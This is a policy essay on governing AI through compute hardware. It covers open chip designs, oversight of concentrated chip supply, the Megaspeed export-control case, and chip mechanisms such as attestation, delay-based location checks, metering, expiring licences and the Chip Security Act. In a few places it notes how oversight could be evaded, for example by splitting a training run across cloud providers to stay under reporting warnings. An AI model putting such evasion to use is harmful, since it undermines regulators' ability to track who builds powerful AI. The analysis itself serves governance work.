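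If Aldine also hands over the Plover's design files, Corran saves most of the design work. It still needs a compiler, production time at a foundry and a supply of fast memory. Aldine could not provide the foundry time or the memory, because other companies control them. Unlike the transistor firms, though, Corran does not have to build a factory.

The mouse study is a poor guide to the supply of chips. Two laboratories can breed from the same strain without either ending up with fewer mice, but two university groups that share 1,000 Plovers each get half the computing time. Wider permission to use Plovers would let new researchers join the queue but would not shorten it.

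Much of what surrounds a chip can be copied, though, so the comparison with mice and gene data is closer here. Aldine could publish its compiler and technical manuals and drop its ban on reporting faults, and still have as many Plovers for its own use. Groups that already rent the chip could then share their methods, and others could check their results. Given the mouse and Celera studies, it is reasonable to expect more varied research as a result, at least among groups that can get some computing time.

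Chip licensees may also need training like Bell's courses, because a company can receive a complete set of design files and still struggle to use them if the engineers who understand the chip work elsewhere. The transistor study suggests that good documentation can spread much of what those engineers know, since firms that had neither attended the courses nor taken one of the first licences produced about 60% of the extra citations.

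Telecommunications is the most relevant part of the 1956 case for competition between chipmakers. Bell's rivals could use its patents but could not connect their telephones to its network. A chip designer licensed to copy an Nvidia processor could face a similar problem if it had no right to use NVLink, the interconnect that links the processor to the rest of a customer's machine. The parallel is incomplete because chip designers can use Ethernet or the open UALink standard instead. They also have more potential customers than Bell's rivals did, since several large companies buy accelerators from more than one supplier.

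At most, these studies support a prediction about whether opening the TPU design would raise or lower AI research, and about who would benefit. Their estimates, including the 17% and 135% figures, can't be used to predict the size of the change. Small firms and new researchers gain the most when permission is their main obstacle, and much less when they also lack money, machines or customers.

### Would owners still invest in new designs?

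Owners often argue that they would spend less on research if they had to share the results. Aghion's lecture slides *Économie de la science* (2016) call this the appropriability view. In the simplest version of this view, research has a basic stage and an applied stage, and earns money only after the applied stage. If outsiders can take over a project for free after the basic stage, investors have less reason to fund that stage.

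Bell's behavior did not fit this view, at least in the short run. After the decree, Bell built on its own patents somewhat less, but the drop was less than a third the size of the increase in other companies' use of them. Bell Labs grew from 10,000 staff in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. Bell also focused more on telecommunications, the only business still open to it.

Bell had unusual protection, however. Regulators set its profits as a return on its investment, so it had little reason to cut research. The decree also made only existing patents free to use and let Bell charge for new ones. A chip company that competes for every sale and expects to share each future design could respond quite differently.

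The mouse study has a similar limit. Many of the people who created the mice were academics like Rajewsky, who wanted to answer scientific questions and publish. They had little to lose when DuPont relaxed its terms, and may have gained because more colleagues could use their mice. Their behaviour does not show whether DuPont would have paid to develop another technology under the relaxed terms.

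The wartime licences are the most direct evidence on commercial inventors. Baten, Bianchi and Moser found that compulsory licensing in the United States was associated with 28% more invention in Germany in the affected fields. The true effect may be larger, because those fields already had weaker prospects. Competition from American firms might have pushed the Germans to invent more. But the German companies lost inventions they had already made, and they had no reason to expect the same loss in peacetime. Aldine, by contrast, would have to decide whether to spend billions on its next chip knowing that it must share the chip.

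## Does a small circle of partners make public oversight easier?

To oversee the most powerful AI systems, a government needs to know who has enough AI chips to build one, where the chips are, and what people use them for. This is easier to find out when only a few companies make and buy the chips. But the government may come to depend on those companies for information, and the companies gain power over who can build advanced AI.

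### Why fewer companies may be easier to oversee

*Computing Power and the Governance of AI* (Sastry et al., 2024) makes the best-known case for overseeing AI through its hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) bases the argument on three properties of compute. Authorities can detect it because large training runs need buildings and a lot of electricity, deny people access to it by controlling chip sales, and measure it by counting a chip's operations. Training data and finished models are harder to control in these ways, partly because people can copy them.

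When fewer companies hold the chips, inspectors have fewer places to visit. Suppose a public team can make 40 data centre inspections a year. If Aldine, a fictional company, has sold its Plover accelerator to 20 data centres, the team can visit each one twice a year. If it has sold to 2,000, the team can visit each one only once every 50 years. Having fewer buyers also makes it easier to work out who is responsible when chips go missing.

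Cloud companies already keep many of the records an authority would want. Their billing systems record how many chip-hours each customer used, on which accelerators, and how the machines were connected. Researchers have used similar signals, such as power use and network traffic, to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. However, Ansari notes that nobody has systematically tested this method on customers who disguise their work.

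The number of cloud providers matters because each one sees only its own customers' use. Egan and Heim, whose work Ansari cites, propose that providers count each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of a legal threshold, without reading the customer's data or code. The run of 10^25 operations described earlier takes about 7 million chip-hours. A provider that warned at half that amount would notice a customer who did the whole run there, but a customer who managed to split the run equally among four providers would use only 1.75 million chip-hours at each and trigger no warning. An authority could combine the records of four providers fairly easily, but with 200 it would need a central register.

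Oversight through cloud providers works less well once a model is finished. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that training customers are usually large and identifiable, whereas people who use a finished model send huge numbers of small, often automated requests. Checking those requests also intrudes more on users' privacy. If the developer publishes the weights, people can run the model on their own machines, where cloud providers have no record of its use.

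### What a small circle can hide

Sales records are little help in tracking chips that a company makes for its own use. When Google installs a TPU in its own data centre, it has no outside customer to check and no sale to report. Outsiders have only rough estimates of how many TPUs are made. An authority could still ask the foundry for the number, if it had the legal power to demand an answer.

Electricity use is another clue, but it is not enough on its own to distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation. Ansari found no published study of how often a test based on electricity use would raise a false alarm.

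Even where companies must report their training compute, authorities mostly can't check the figures. Ansari found that the EU, the US and the UK had all relied on the companies' own figures and had no independent technical way to verify them. Concentration makes each company's accuracy more important. Epoch AI estimates that Google owns about a quarter of the world's AI compute. If Google underreported its compute by 20%, about 5% of the world total would be missing from the records.

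Trade secrecy can make public oversight harder. Aldine has good reason to keep the Plover's circuit plans secret. But it might also claim that its customer list and production figures are trade secrets, even though nobody could use them to build a Plover. An authority can agree to receive such information in confidence, but the public then has to trust the authority's account.

A small circle of partners also means few independent experts on the chip. If only Aldine and two partners have worked closely with the Plover, almost everyone who understands it depends on Aldine for pay or chips. Officials who want to know how to test it may have to ask the company they are inspecting.

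Having few suppliers can also make it harder to punish one of them. If Aldine provided most of a country's accelerators, a minister who stopped its sales would also delay work at hospitals, universities and banks. The minister might therefore hesitate to hold Aldine responsible, even though doing so would be easy in principle.

### Five ways to attach oversight to access

Authorities could attach oversight to access in at least five ways. Some already have legal force, but mostly in a narrow form.

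| Option | Who sees what | Who can refuse | Legal position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer checks | The seller sees how a data centre screens its customers; officials can ask for the results | The data centre, though it may then be unable to buy chips | US export rules require them for many sales to foreign data centres |
| Reports on large clusters | Officials see the size and location of a cluster, not the programs on it | Nobody lawfully, if reporting is compulsory | The US revoked its general duty in 2025; narrower shipment reports remain |
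| Auditor access | Auditors see whatever records and machines the licence names | The owner, by giving up the licence | US officials inspect some foreign sites; the EU can appoint experts to evaluate models, not chips |
| Public-interest supply terms | The parties see the contract; the public sees what they publish | Either party, before signing | No general US duty to supply; authorities sometimes set terms when they approve a merger |
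| Researcher access | Approved researchers test the hardware and publish results | The owner, by giving up the approval | US chip-export rules concentrate on customers and their owners, not on research |

**Customer checks** have the strongest legal backing. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued a rule on them in November 2026. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains that a company selling advanced chips to a foreign data centre must obtain the results of the centre's checks on its customers, including who owns them. The seller needs an export licence if it knows that the centre will provide companies based in China or certain other countries with more compute than a low limit, equal to about 758 Nvidia H100s.

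If a data centre refuses to answer, BIS will presume that the seller knows about a prohibited use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. Sellers therefore have a strong reason to demand answers, but they must judge for themselves whether the answers are true. The rule does not cover chips installed in the United States. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) also questions whether BIS has the legal authority for every part of the rule, because Congress has not passed a bill that would extend export controls to remote use of chips.

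**Reporting of large clusters** would cover more of what Google does, because companies would have to report the machines themselves rather than sales of them. A US executive order of October 2023 required reports on clusters that could perform more than 10^20 operations a second and had very fast internal networks. Reaching that speed takes roughly 100,000 H100 chips, each with a peak of about 10^15 operations a second. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. Ansari argues that it had at least shown that such reporting was practical, though nobody had tested whether the reports would be accurate if a company wanted to mislead.

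The November rule brought back a small part of this reporting. Suppliers that send advanced chips to US-based companies' sites in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil can avoid a licence requirement if they report the shipments to BIS each month. Officials can see from these reports where the chips went, but not how they are being used.

If Aldine picks and pays its own auditor, the auditor risks losing a client by reporting bad news. A public body could avoid this by choosing the auditor and charging Aldine for the audit. The licence would also have to specify what the auditor may see, such as purchase records, machine rooms or design files.

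Existing powers and agreements allow only partial public oversight. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission appoint independent experts to evaluate general-purpose models. The UK's AI Security Institute tests models before release, but only when their developers agree. US officials can inspect a buyer's site abroad only if the host country cooperates.

**Public-interest supply terms** might reserve some chips for universities or hospitals. Suppose Aldine sells 50,000 Plovers to a cloud company on condition that it sets aside 1,000 of them for academic research. If the company rents those chips to a bank instead, a university probably can't sue, because it never signed the contract. A government could enforce the promise more easily if it signed the contract itself or made the reservation a condition of a subsidy.

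**Researcher access** could be a condition of a merger approval or another permit. An authority might require Aldine to rent Plovers to qualified researchers at the normal price and let them publish any faults they find after giving Aldine 90 days to fix them. The condition would have to override any contract that bans publication. Who selects the researchers would also matter. Google, for example, lends TPUs to academics but chooses the recipients itself.

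### Megaspeed and the limits of a seller's checks

Megaspeed, a cloud company based in Singapore, is a test of how well a chip seller can police its customers. The research group C4ADS linked it to $4.6 billion in hardware purchases, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. Megaspeed was an official Nvidia cloud partner, a status that brings preferred access to chips. US authorities suspect it of diverting restricted chips to China. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and no court has found that it broke the law.

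The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, after its monitoring picked up suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to the company. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents and Singaporean officers inspected a Megaspeed site and interviewed the company's chief executive. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. The two departments gave this account in November 2026 without announcing any charges against Megaspeed, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

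Nvidia's ban shows how quickly a seller can act. CBS News' *5 key takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony today* reports that Nvidia employees had visited a Megaspeed data centre, where some staff did not want them to examine the systems. Huang testified on 3 December 2026 that this led to the ban. A private company can usually stop selling to a customer it distrusts, so Nvidia did not need to prove a crime.

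It is less clear whether the ban worked. RedState's *Commerce Praises Lutnick While Dodging the Biggest Question in the Nvidia Scandal* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, a technology expert at the Council on Foreign Relations, said Megaspeed kept buying chips afterwards. He also asked whether the ban covered two Megaspeed subsidiaries. The departments' statement did not address either point. If McGuire is right, banning one company by name did little to restrict the wider group.

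Nvidia also gave the public an incomplete account. In November 2025, five months after the ban, Huang said in an interview that the company had found "no diversion" of its chips to China, but he did not disclose that it had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a major customer. He told senators in 2026 that Nvidia's investigations at the time had not led it to believe that Megaspeed diverted chips, according to Engadget's *6 key takeaways from Jensen Huang's Senate Banking Committee testimony*. Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of lying, which he denied. Nvidia could have distrusted Megaspeed without having evidence of diversion, because a customer's resistance to inspection does not prove smuggling.

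Lawmakers have also questioned whether Nvidia had adequate controls. After Nvidia's general counsel testified in private, Representative Brian Mast said the company probably had controls suited to a maker of video game chips, according to *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), a story from the US broadcaster NPR that KIOS republished. The Justice Department has sent Nvidia subpoenas about possible smuggling, but a person familiar with the inquiries told NPR that investigators do not regard the company as a target.

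The US Commerce Department restricted Megaspeed about 17 months after Nvidia banned it. Commerce added Megaspeed and six other companies to the Entity List, the US trade blacklist, on 23 November 2026. Ten days earlier, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had said that four agencies had wanted the listing for months and that the decision belonged to Commerce. The delay may not have been specific to Megaspeed, because Commerce had listed no companies since October 2025, according to *US blacklists Alibaba subsidiary and Megaspeed linked to Nvidia scandal* (2026).

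Nvidia's role in the government's investigation is also in dispute. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Commerce agents had investigated for months until Nvidia's legal team contacted them, and that the case then went to the Justice Department. That sequence does not prove that Nvidia caused the change. Commerce says it followed proper procedure, and House Democrats are investigating whether Nvidia influenced the department.

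Trump and Vice President JD Vance have also intervened in Nvidia's affairs. Huang resigned on 12 November, while the board was looking into reports that a foreign intelligence agency had targeted him. The two men pressed the directors to bring him back, and the directors did so on the day of the listing. This gives the public a reason to want a check independent of both Nvidia and the White House, though it does not show that Trump or Vance interfered with the Megaspeed case.

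Commerce acted on the risk that chips could reach unauthorised users, and the listed companies now need export licences that officials will normally refuse, according to Qazinform's *U.S. blacklists Nvidia-linked Megaspeed* (2026). The listing itself does not establish guilt. The Chinese technology group Alibaba says its subsidiary, which was also listed, never diverted restricted chips.

McGuire argues that listing Megaspeed adds almost nothing, because Commerce left out a designation that extends such restrictions to more foreign-made goods. Nvidia has most of its chips made in Taiwan. *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* (Tom's Hardware) disagrees, because a separate US rule already covers advanced AI chips wherever they are made.

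Singapore police found insufficient evidence that Megaspeed's former chief executive committed offences over suspected false declarations about server purchases, according to Head Topics' *US says Megaspeed probe began in 2024 over export control breaches*. They are still investigating the company and six other people.

Huang has admitted that smugglers take computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he says the problem is among "our customers' customers' customers". Selling to fewer direct buyers would not solve a problem that far down the chain. If Nvidia sold to only 20 cloud companies and each had 50 business customers, there would still be 1,000 companies to check, and some of them could rent their capacity to others.

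### The seller as gatekeeper

Nvidia has since tightened its terms. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* reports that it will require certain clouds outside the US to install Fleet Intelligence, a tool that verifies the identity and location of its chips for BIS audits. The requirement applies to "neoclouds", companies that mainly rent out AI hardware. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery, but TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed any penalties for customers who fail to comply.

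The tool still monitors only a small share of Nvidia's chips, just over 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Even if each were as powerful as three H100s, they would make up about 2.5% of the Nvidia compute sold by the end of 2025, based on Epoch AI's estimates. Nvidia also writes the software that officials will use to audit its customers, so an error in the tool could mislead Nvidia and BIS in the same way.

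Officials could check the tool's results without inspecting every machine. Suppose a data centre reports that it has 10,000 GPUs but 5% are missing. An inspector who picks 60 serial numbers at random and looks for those chips has about a 95% chance of finding that at least one is missing, because the chance that all 60 are present is 0.95^60, or about 5%. The inspector would have to choose the numbers without warning, so that the operator could not bring in chips from another site.

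Nvidia has reportedly gone further than the law required. In November 2026, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had told cloud providers to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese customers under new contracts. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia caps Chinese cloud customers at 49%, FT reports* (2026) says that sales staff gave this instruction verbally and that Nvidia has neither published nor confirmed it. TechRadar's *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* reports that Nvidia has also cut the number of Asian companies allowed to buy its AI chips by more than half this year.

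After the government's rule took effect on 19 November, some sellers tightened their own restrictions and refused to supply clouds that rented any capacity to Chinese companies, according to Leon's *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU*, which relays a CNBC report. The rule allows some such rental. Sellers may have decided that a complete ban was safer than judging each customer, but a cloud with lawful business could lose its supply as a result.

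Companies have more ways to challenge a public decision than a private one. Commerce published its listing of Alibaba's subsidiary, and Alibaba says it will fight the decision by all legal means. BIS is also accepting public comments on its new rule for 60 days. A cloud provider that loses its chips because of a verbal instruction from Nvidia may not be able to prove what the instruction was.

Aldine could exploit this lack of scrutiny. If Dunmore, a rival AI company, wanted to buy Plovers, Aldine could refuse and claim that Dunmore's customers posed a security risk. Nobody outside Aldine could easily tell whether the risk was real. Written criteria, reasons for each refusal and a right of appeal to a public body would make such a pretext harder to use. They would also slow Aldine down when a customer really was dangerous, so the company might need the power to suspend sales for a few weeks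 while the public body decided.

### Which checks need independent outsiders?

Authorities can trace chips more easily when there are few manufacturers, but they do not need those manufacturers to have few customers. Nvidia can record each GPU's serial number whether it sells to 20 companies or 2,000. If every manufacturer had to report those numbers and each later owner had to register the transfer, officials could track the chips through a fairly open market. They would have more sites to inspect, but random checks would keep the extra work manageable.

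Checking customers requires both the seller and an outside inspector. The seller knows what it shipped and can stop the next delivery, but it loses money each time it turns a customer away. An outside inspector doesn't have that conflict of interest but needs the seller's records. In the Megaspeed case, Commerce had to ask Nvidia for its sales data, and Nvidia's staff had no legal power to search a customer's site.

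People who do not depend on the hardware owner at all are needed to answer other questions, such as whether a chip has a hidden fault, whether the owner treats its rivals fairly, and whether it reports its own compute honestly. A partner may know the answers but have reason to keep quiet if it wants next year's chips. Admitting more partners would not help much if they all depended on the same supplier. A few university groups with guaranteed access and the right to publish could do more.

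Oversight that relies on a few manufacturers may also become less effective over time. Ansari argues that the period when concentrated chipmaking makes such control possible is ending. If a new manufacturer abroad did not report its sales, even an accurate register of Nvidia's and Google's chips would cover a shrinking share of the world's compute.

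## Can the chips themselves enforce the terms?

A contract that limits who may use a chip, or where, only works if somebody notices when a customer breaks it. Hardware-enabled mechanisms could detect some of these breaches. They are functions in a chip or its firmware (the low-level software that starts and controls the chip) that report on or limit the chip's use. They suit some terms much better than others. They can help to show that a chip is still in Malaysia, or count how much work it has done, but they can't detect whether the person renting it works for a competitor, or whether a cloud company has kept a promise to reserve 1,000 chips for universities.

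Ansari's April 2026 taxonomy grades 20 ways of governing AI through hardware on a four-step scale. "Currently deployable" means that working systems or prototypes exist. "Near-term" ideas need more engineering but no basic research. Ideas that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones are only concepts. Ansari took the ratings from published research and chose the more cautious one where sources disagreed, so the ratings may lag behind what chip companies have built in private.

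| Mechanism | What it could do | What people have to trust | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed identity and attestation | Show which chip is answering and whether its firmware is genuine | The chip's secret key and the verifier | Near-term with today's commercial technology; requires R&D to withstand hostile states |
| Location verification | Show that a chip is within some distance of a server | The same, plus the servers | Near-term in software; requires R&D in hardware |
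| Metering | Count a chip's operations | The counter and whoever adds up the readings | Requires R&D |
| Expiring operating licence | Slow or stop a chip that lacks permission | Whoever signs the licences | Requires R&D; remote shut-off is politically speculative |
| Flexible guarantees | Prove claims about a program, or enforce rules on it | A sealed enclosure, a second processor and whoever sets the rules | Requires R&D |

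### Proving a chip's identity

The other mechanisms depend on attestation, a signed statement from a chip about what it is and what firmware it runs. The manufacturer puts a different secret key in each chip. The chip signs messages with this key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature without learning the secret key. When the chip starts, it loads only firmware that its maker has signed. It can then measure its firmware and settings, sign the results and send them to a verifier, which compares them with the values a genuine, unaltered chip should give.

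Nvidia already offers attestation in Fleet Intelligence, the monitoring tool it is imposing on some overseas clouds. Nvidia says a program on the customer's server collects the signed measurements and sends them to an Nvidia service, which returns a pass or a fail. The checks run daily or on demand. Anyone can inspect the program's source code, but Nvidia controls the root key, the reference values and the service that compares them, so an official who accepts a pass is trusting Nvidia for all three. The tool can attest only Nvidia's two latest chip generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. It can monitor the older H100 but not attest it, although Ansari reports that the H100 contains the necessary hardware.

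A pass shows that a real chip with the right firmware responded, but not where the chip is, who is using it or what program it is running.

### Working out where a chip is

Delay-based location verification works because no signal travels faster than light. A landmark, which is a server at a known place, sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number and returns it at once. The landmark checks the signature to confirm that the right chip answered, and measures the round-trip time.

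Light covers about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre. If the reply arrives after 10 milliseconds, the signal spent at most 5 milliseconds travelling each way, so the chip is no further away than:

200 km per ms × (10 ms ÷ 2) = 1,000 km

Light moves faster in a vacuum than in a cable, at about 300 km per millisecond. A strict limit on the distance that assumes nothing about the cables is therefore 300 km/ms × 5 ms = 1,500 km.

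Real replies take longer than these sums suggest, because cables bend, switches hold up traffic and the chip needs time to produce a signature. Suppose these delays used up 4 of the 10 milliseconds. The chip would then be within 600 km by fibre, but the landmark measures only the total time, so the fibre estimate would still be 1,000 km. Each extra millisecond adds 100 km to the fibre estimate and 150 km to the strict limit. Network congestion may therefore prevent an honest operator from proving that its data centre is in the right country, but it can't make a distant chip seem close. Repeating the test and keeping the shortest time reduces the error.

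How precise the check must be depends on the chip's location. Singapore is more than 2,000 km from mainland China, so a chip that answers a Singapore landmark within 13 milliseconds cannot be on the mainland, even under the strict limit. The location of a chip in a data centre 100 km from a border is much harder to verify. Even with a landmark beside the data centre, the reply would have to arrive within two thirds of a millisecond, and ordinary delays alone might take that long.

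Researchers have demonstrated the method on H100 chips, using ordinary Google cloud servers as landmarks, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The satellite positioning used in phones would not work because its signals are too weak to pass through the walls of a data centre.

*Location Verification for AI Chips*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, estimates that a software-only system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Transformer cites a larger IAPS estimate of 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, which comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. Even the highest figure is less than 0.01% of Nvidia's annual data-centre revenue of $193.7 billion.

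A chip must be running to answer a landmark server, so the timing check reveals little about chips in transit or in a warehouse, as IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* points out. IAPS suggests using the check as a first alarm and sending inspectors, or asking for a live video tour, when something looks wrong.

Nvidia's location feature began as an option for data-centre operators, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia details new software that enables location tracking for AI GPUs*. TechRound reports that the feature times messages between customers' machines and Nvidia's servers. When Nvidia made the tool compulsory, it didn't say when the requirement would start or exactly how it would check location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). So outsiders can't yet judge how accurate the check will be.

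### Counting a chip's operations

A meter would record how many operations a chip had performed, so that an authority could compare a developer's reported training compute with the chips' records. The H100 already has counters for its operations, its memory use and the data it exchanges with other chips. Engineers designed these counters to find faults, and Ansari considers them good enough only where the data centre's operator cooperates.

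A stronger design would spread thousands of small security circuits across the chip. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. Ansari doubts that circuits so small would have room for all the protection they need.

One chip's reading is weak evidence of whether it is part of a large training run. The 10^25 run described earlier would occupy around 9,600 chips for 30 days, but 9,600 chips running unrelated small jobs would show the same readings. The meters would also have to record which chips were working together, and an authority would have to add up the readings without counting the same work twice.

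A count of operations is also only a rough guide to what a model can do. Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with less compute, so a threshold that covers the most powerful models one year may miss equally powerful ones a few years later.

Nobody has built a working meter of this kind. Ansari cites an estimate that leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop one, and that the new chips would take another four years to become common enough to matter. If the firms started at the end of 2026, the meters would come into wide use between mid-2032 and the end of 2034.

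### Licences that expire

An operating licence would be a short message, signed by an authority, that names a chip, the amount of work it may do and an expiry date. The chip stores the authority's public key in permanent memory and uses it to check the signature. It then subtracts each operation from its allowance. When the allowance or the time runs out, the chip slows down or stops until it receives a new licence.

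Suppose Aldine's Plover accelerator performs 4×10^14 useful operations a second, the speed assumed earlier, and gets a licence for 10^21 operations. The licence would last about 29 days. Under one scheme from the US research organisation RAND, which Ansari describes, a GPU with an expired licence falls to 1% of its normal performance. The Plover would then need about eight years to repeat those 29 days of work.

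Intel has sold a milder version of this idea, its On Demand service, which switches on extra processor features for customers who buy them. The service shows that a chip can check a permission, but a government whose AI programme depends on getting past the check has much more reason to attack it than a customer who wants an extra feature. Sastry and colleagues called remote enforcement through hardware "highly speculative" in 2024, and Ansari still found no version that could withstand a determined state.

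If the check needs new circuits, it will not cover chips that people already own. Customers would have to replace those chips before a licence scheme covered most of the world's compute, and data centre operators have little reason to hurry if the old chips don't need permission to run.

### Guarantees that people can reprogram

A meter counts one thing, which its designers have to choose years in advance. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a device, called a flexHEG, that could check different claims as needs change. A sealed enclosure would hold the accelerator, its memory and a second chip called the guarantee processor. All data entering or leaving the accelerator would pass through this processor. If the enclosure detected tampering, it would erase the device's secret keys and could also permanently disable the accelerator.

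Suppose two governments have each promised not to train a model with more than 10^26 operations. The guarantee processors in one country's data centre record the work on each accelerator and exchange signed records. Together they produce a single signed statement that the model stayed under the limit. The other government checks the signature without learning the exact total or seeing the model, the data or the code.

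The device could also enforce rules. It might require a licence only for very large jobs, so that a university using forty chips would never need one. It might pause a training run until the model had taken a safety test. Or it could let a developer encrypt a model's weights so that they worked only on certain devices. A partner could then use the model privately but not copy or change it. This might let more organisations use powerful models, but researchers who wanted to examine the weights would still need the developer's permission.

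To keep the rules current, the guarantee processor could require a firmware update, for example every three months, and block the accelerator if the update did not arrive. Whoever writes those updates has great power over the chips. Petrie and colleagues leave open who that should be, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states. They want the whole design to be open source so that every party can inspect it.

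FlexHEG devices do not exist yet. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they expect early ones to compromise on security and on how complex the rules can be. In April 2025, GPU security features did not cover jobs that ran on several GPUs at once, although Nvidia had suggested that its next generation would. Ansari adds that nobody has published how much the accelerator would slow down if all its traffic had to pass through another processor.

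### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require much less than a flexHEG. ZDNet Korea (2026) reports that the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026. Supporters now hope to attach it to the annual defence bill, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026).

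In June, its House sponsor proposed a version for the defence bill, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026). It would give the Commerce Department 210 days to study the options and a year to issue a final rule. After that, every advanced AI chip exported would need a "chip security mechanism", a reliable way to verify whether someone has illegally diverted it. The definition includes the timing check described above, but also regular inspections of the buyer's site and declarations by a US-based company that controls the chips. The amendment uses the term "attestations" for these declarations, which come from the company rather than the chip.

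Press accounts disagree about whether the bill makes tracking compulsory. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters story, says chipmakers would have to track their chips, but ZDNet Korea says they would not. The June text supports ZDNet Korea, because Commerce could accept inspections alone. The Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026) interprets the committee's version the same way, and estimates that the scheme would need ten extra staff and cost $12 million through 2031.

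Commerce could also keep a record of each exported chip's location and current user, and require sellers to provide that information. It could require companies to report failed checks. If the rules burdened US competitiveness too heavily, Commerce could waive them under certain conditions, after giving Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed analysis.

The text does not direct Commerce to require a kill switch, a location check that needs new hardware, or a function that stops a chip outside an approved area. It does not ban these features either, and it leaves Commerce's other powers intact. It would not apply to chips in the United States, so it would add no check on the TPUs in Google's American data centres. It would not enforce private contract terms anywhere.

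### Is the tracking workable?

Chip companies have questioned whether the technology is ready. In July 2025, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress for a full feasibility review before it legislated, Transformer reports. In March 2026, the association, whose members include Nvidia, called the bill's requirements new, untested and possibly unworkable, according to Infobae.

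Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who co-sponsors the bill and once designed chips as a physicist, says Nvidia took a different position in private. According to Infobae's report on his interview with MIT Technology Review, Nvidia's representatives told him in technical discussions that the company could meet the requirements, but never put this in writing. Nvidia did not confirm his account. Foster wants the bill to pass, so his word alone is weak evidence. But Nvidia has since told some customers to install a tool that verifies location, which would make little sense if it thought the task impossible.

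The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, replies to the trade groups that working prototypes already exist on the H100. It also complains that the groups want proof at a global scale before anyone may deploy the technology at that scale. The prototypes show that the measurement works, but not how often it would raise a false alarm across thousands of data centres. If 100,000 GPUs took a test every day and network delays caused 1% to fail, officials would get 1,000 false alerts a day. Introducing the tests gradually, starting with a few large data centres, would reveal the false-alarm rate at little risk.

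A more serious objection concerns security. Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because hackers could exploit them, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025). The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' proposed Chip Security Act threatens to create new cyber vulnerabilities* compares the bill with the Clipper chip, a failed 1990s US scheme to give the government access to encrypted calls. Transformer answers that a timing check needs neither a kill switch nor a backdoor. That is a good reply for location checks, which only require a chip to sign a number, although any extra software can contain mistakes. It does not work for operating licences, which are meant to let someone stop a chip remotely.

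Companies also fear that foreign customers will not trust chips that report to the US government. Trade groups say compulsory tracking would discourage exports and send business to Chinese rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Jensen Huang Affair Revives Push for Chip Restrictions on Capitol Hill*. Buyers might get something in return, because the bill would have the Commerce Department assess whether countries could face looser export controls on chips with these mechanisms. A cloud company in Malaysia might accept a location check if it meant getting chips sooner. Nvidia's new rule for overseas clouds may soon provide some evidence of how customers react.

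Foster wants to go further. In 2025 he was preparing a bill that would stop chips from starting up without the proper licence, according to Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. He now plans to introduce a licensing proposal in 2027.

### Who would hold the signing key?

If chips need signed licences to work, whoever holds the signing key can stop them by not renewing their licences. The key matters less for a location check, because a chip that doesn't respond is inspected but keeps running in the meantime.

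Aldine, the hardware owner, is the easiest choice to control the licences. It already signs the Plover's firmware, knows the chip best and could respond to a theft within hours. But it would also gain the power to switch off chips it had already sold, which sellers do not normally have. For example, it could let the licences of Dunmore, a rival AI company, expire just before Dunmore launched a new product. Buyers would pay the price of a chip but, much like renters, would depend on Aldine to be able to keep using it.

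A government would answer to courts and voters, at least in a democracy, and could publish its reasons for refusing a licence. Its own companies might prefer that to depending on a competitor, but foreign buyers probably would not. If Washington held the key, it could shut down data centres during a trade dispute, even in countries that had broken no rule about AI. Ansari expects many states to reject such an arrangement, and also warns that a corrupt or oppressive government could use it against its own people. Petrie and colleagues themselves thought states might see fully automatic enforcement as "a violation of sovereignty".

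Several bodies could share control, so that a licence needed more than one signature. Suppose five bodies take part, and each is unavailable, or refuses without good reason, one time in ten. If all five have to sign, a legitimate request succeeds only 59% of the time (0.9^5), and any one of them can block it. If any three signatures are enough, it succeeds 99% of the time, and no two bodies can approve or block a licence on their own. The calculation assumes that the five act independently, which would not be true of five close allies.

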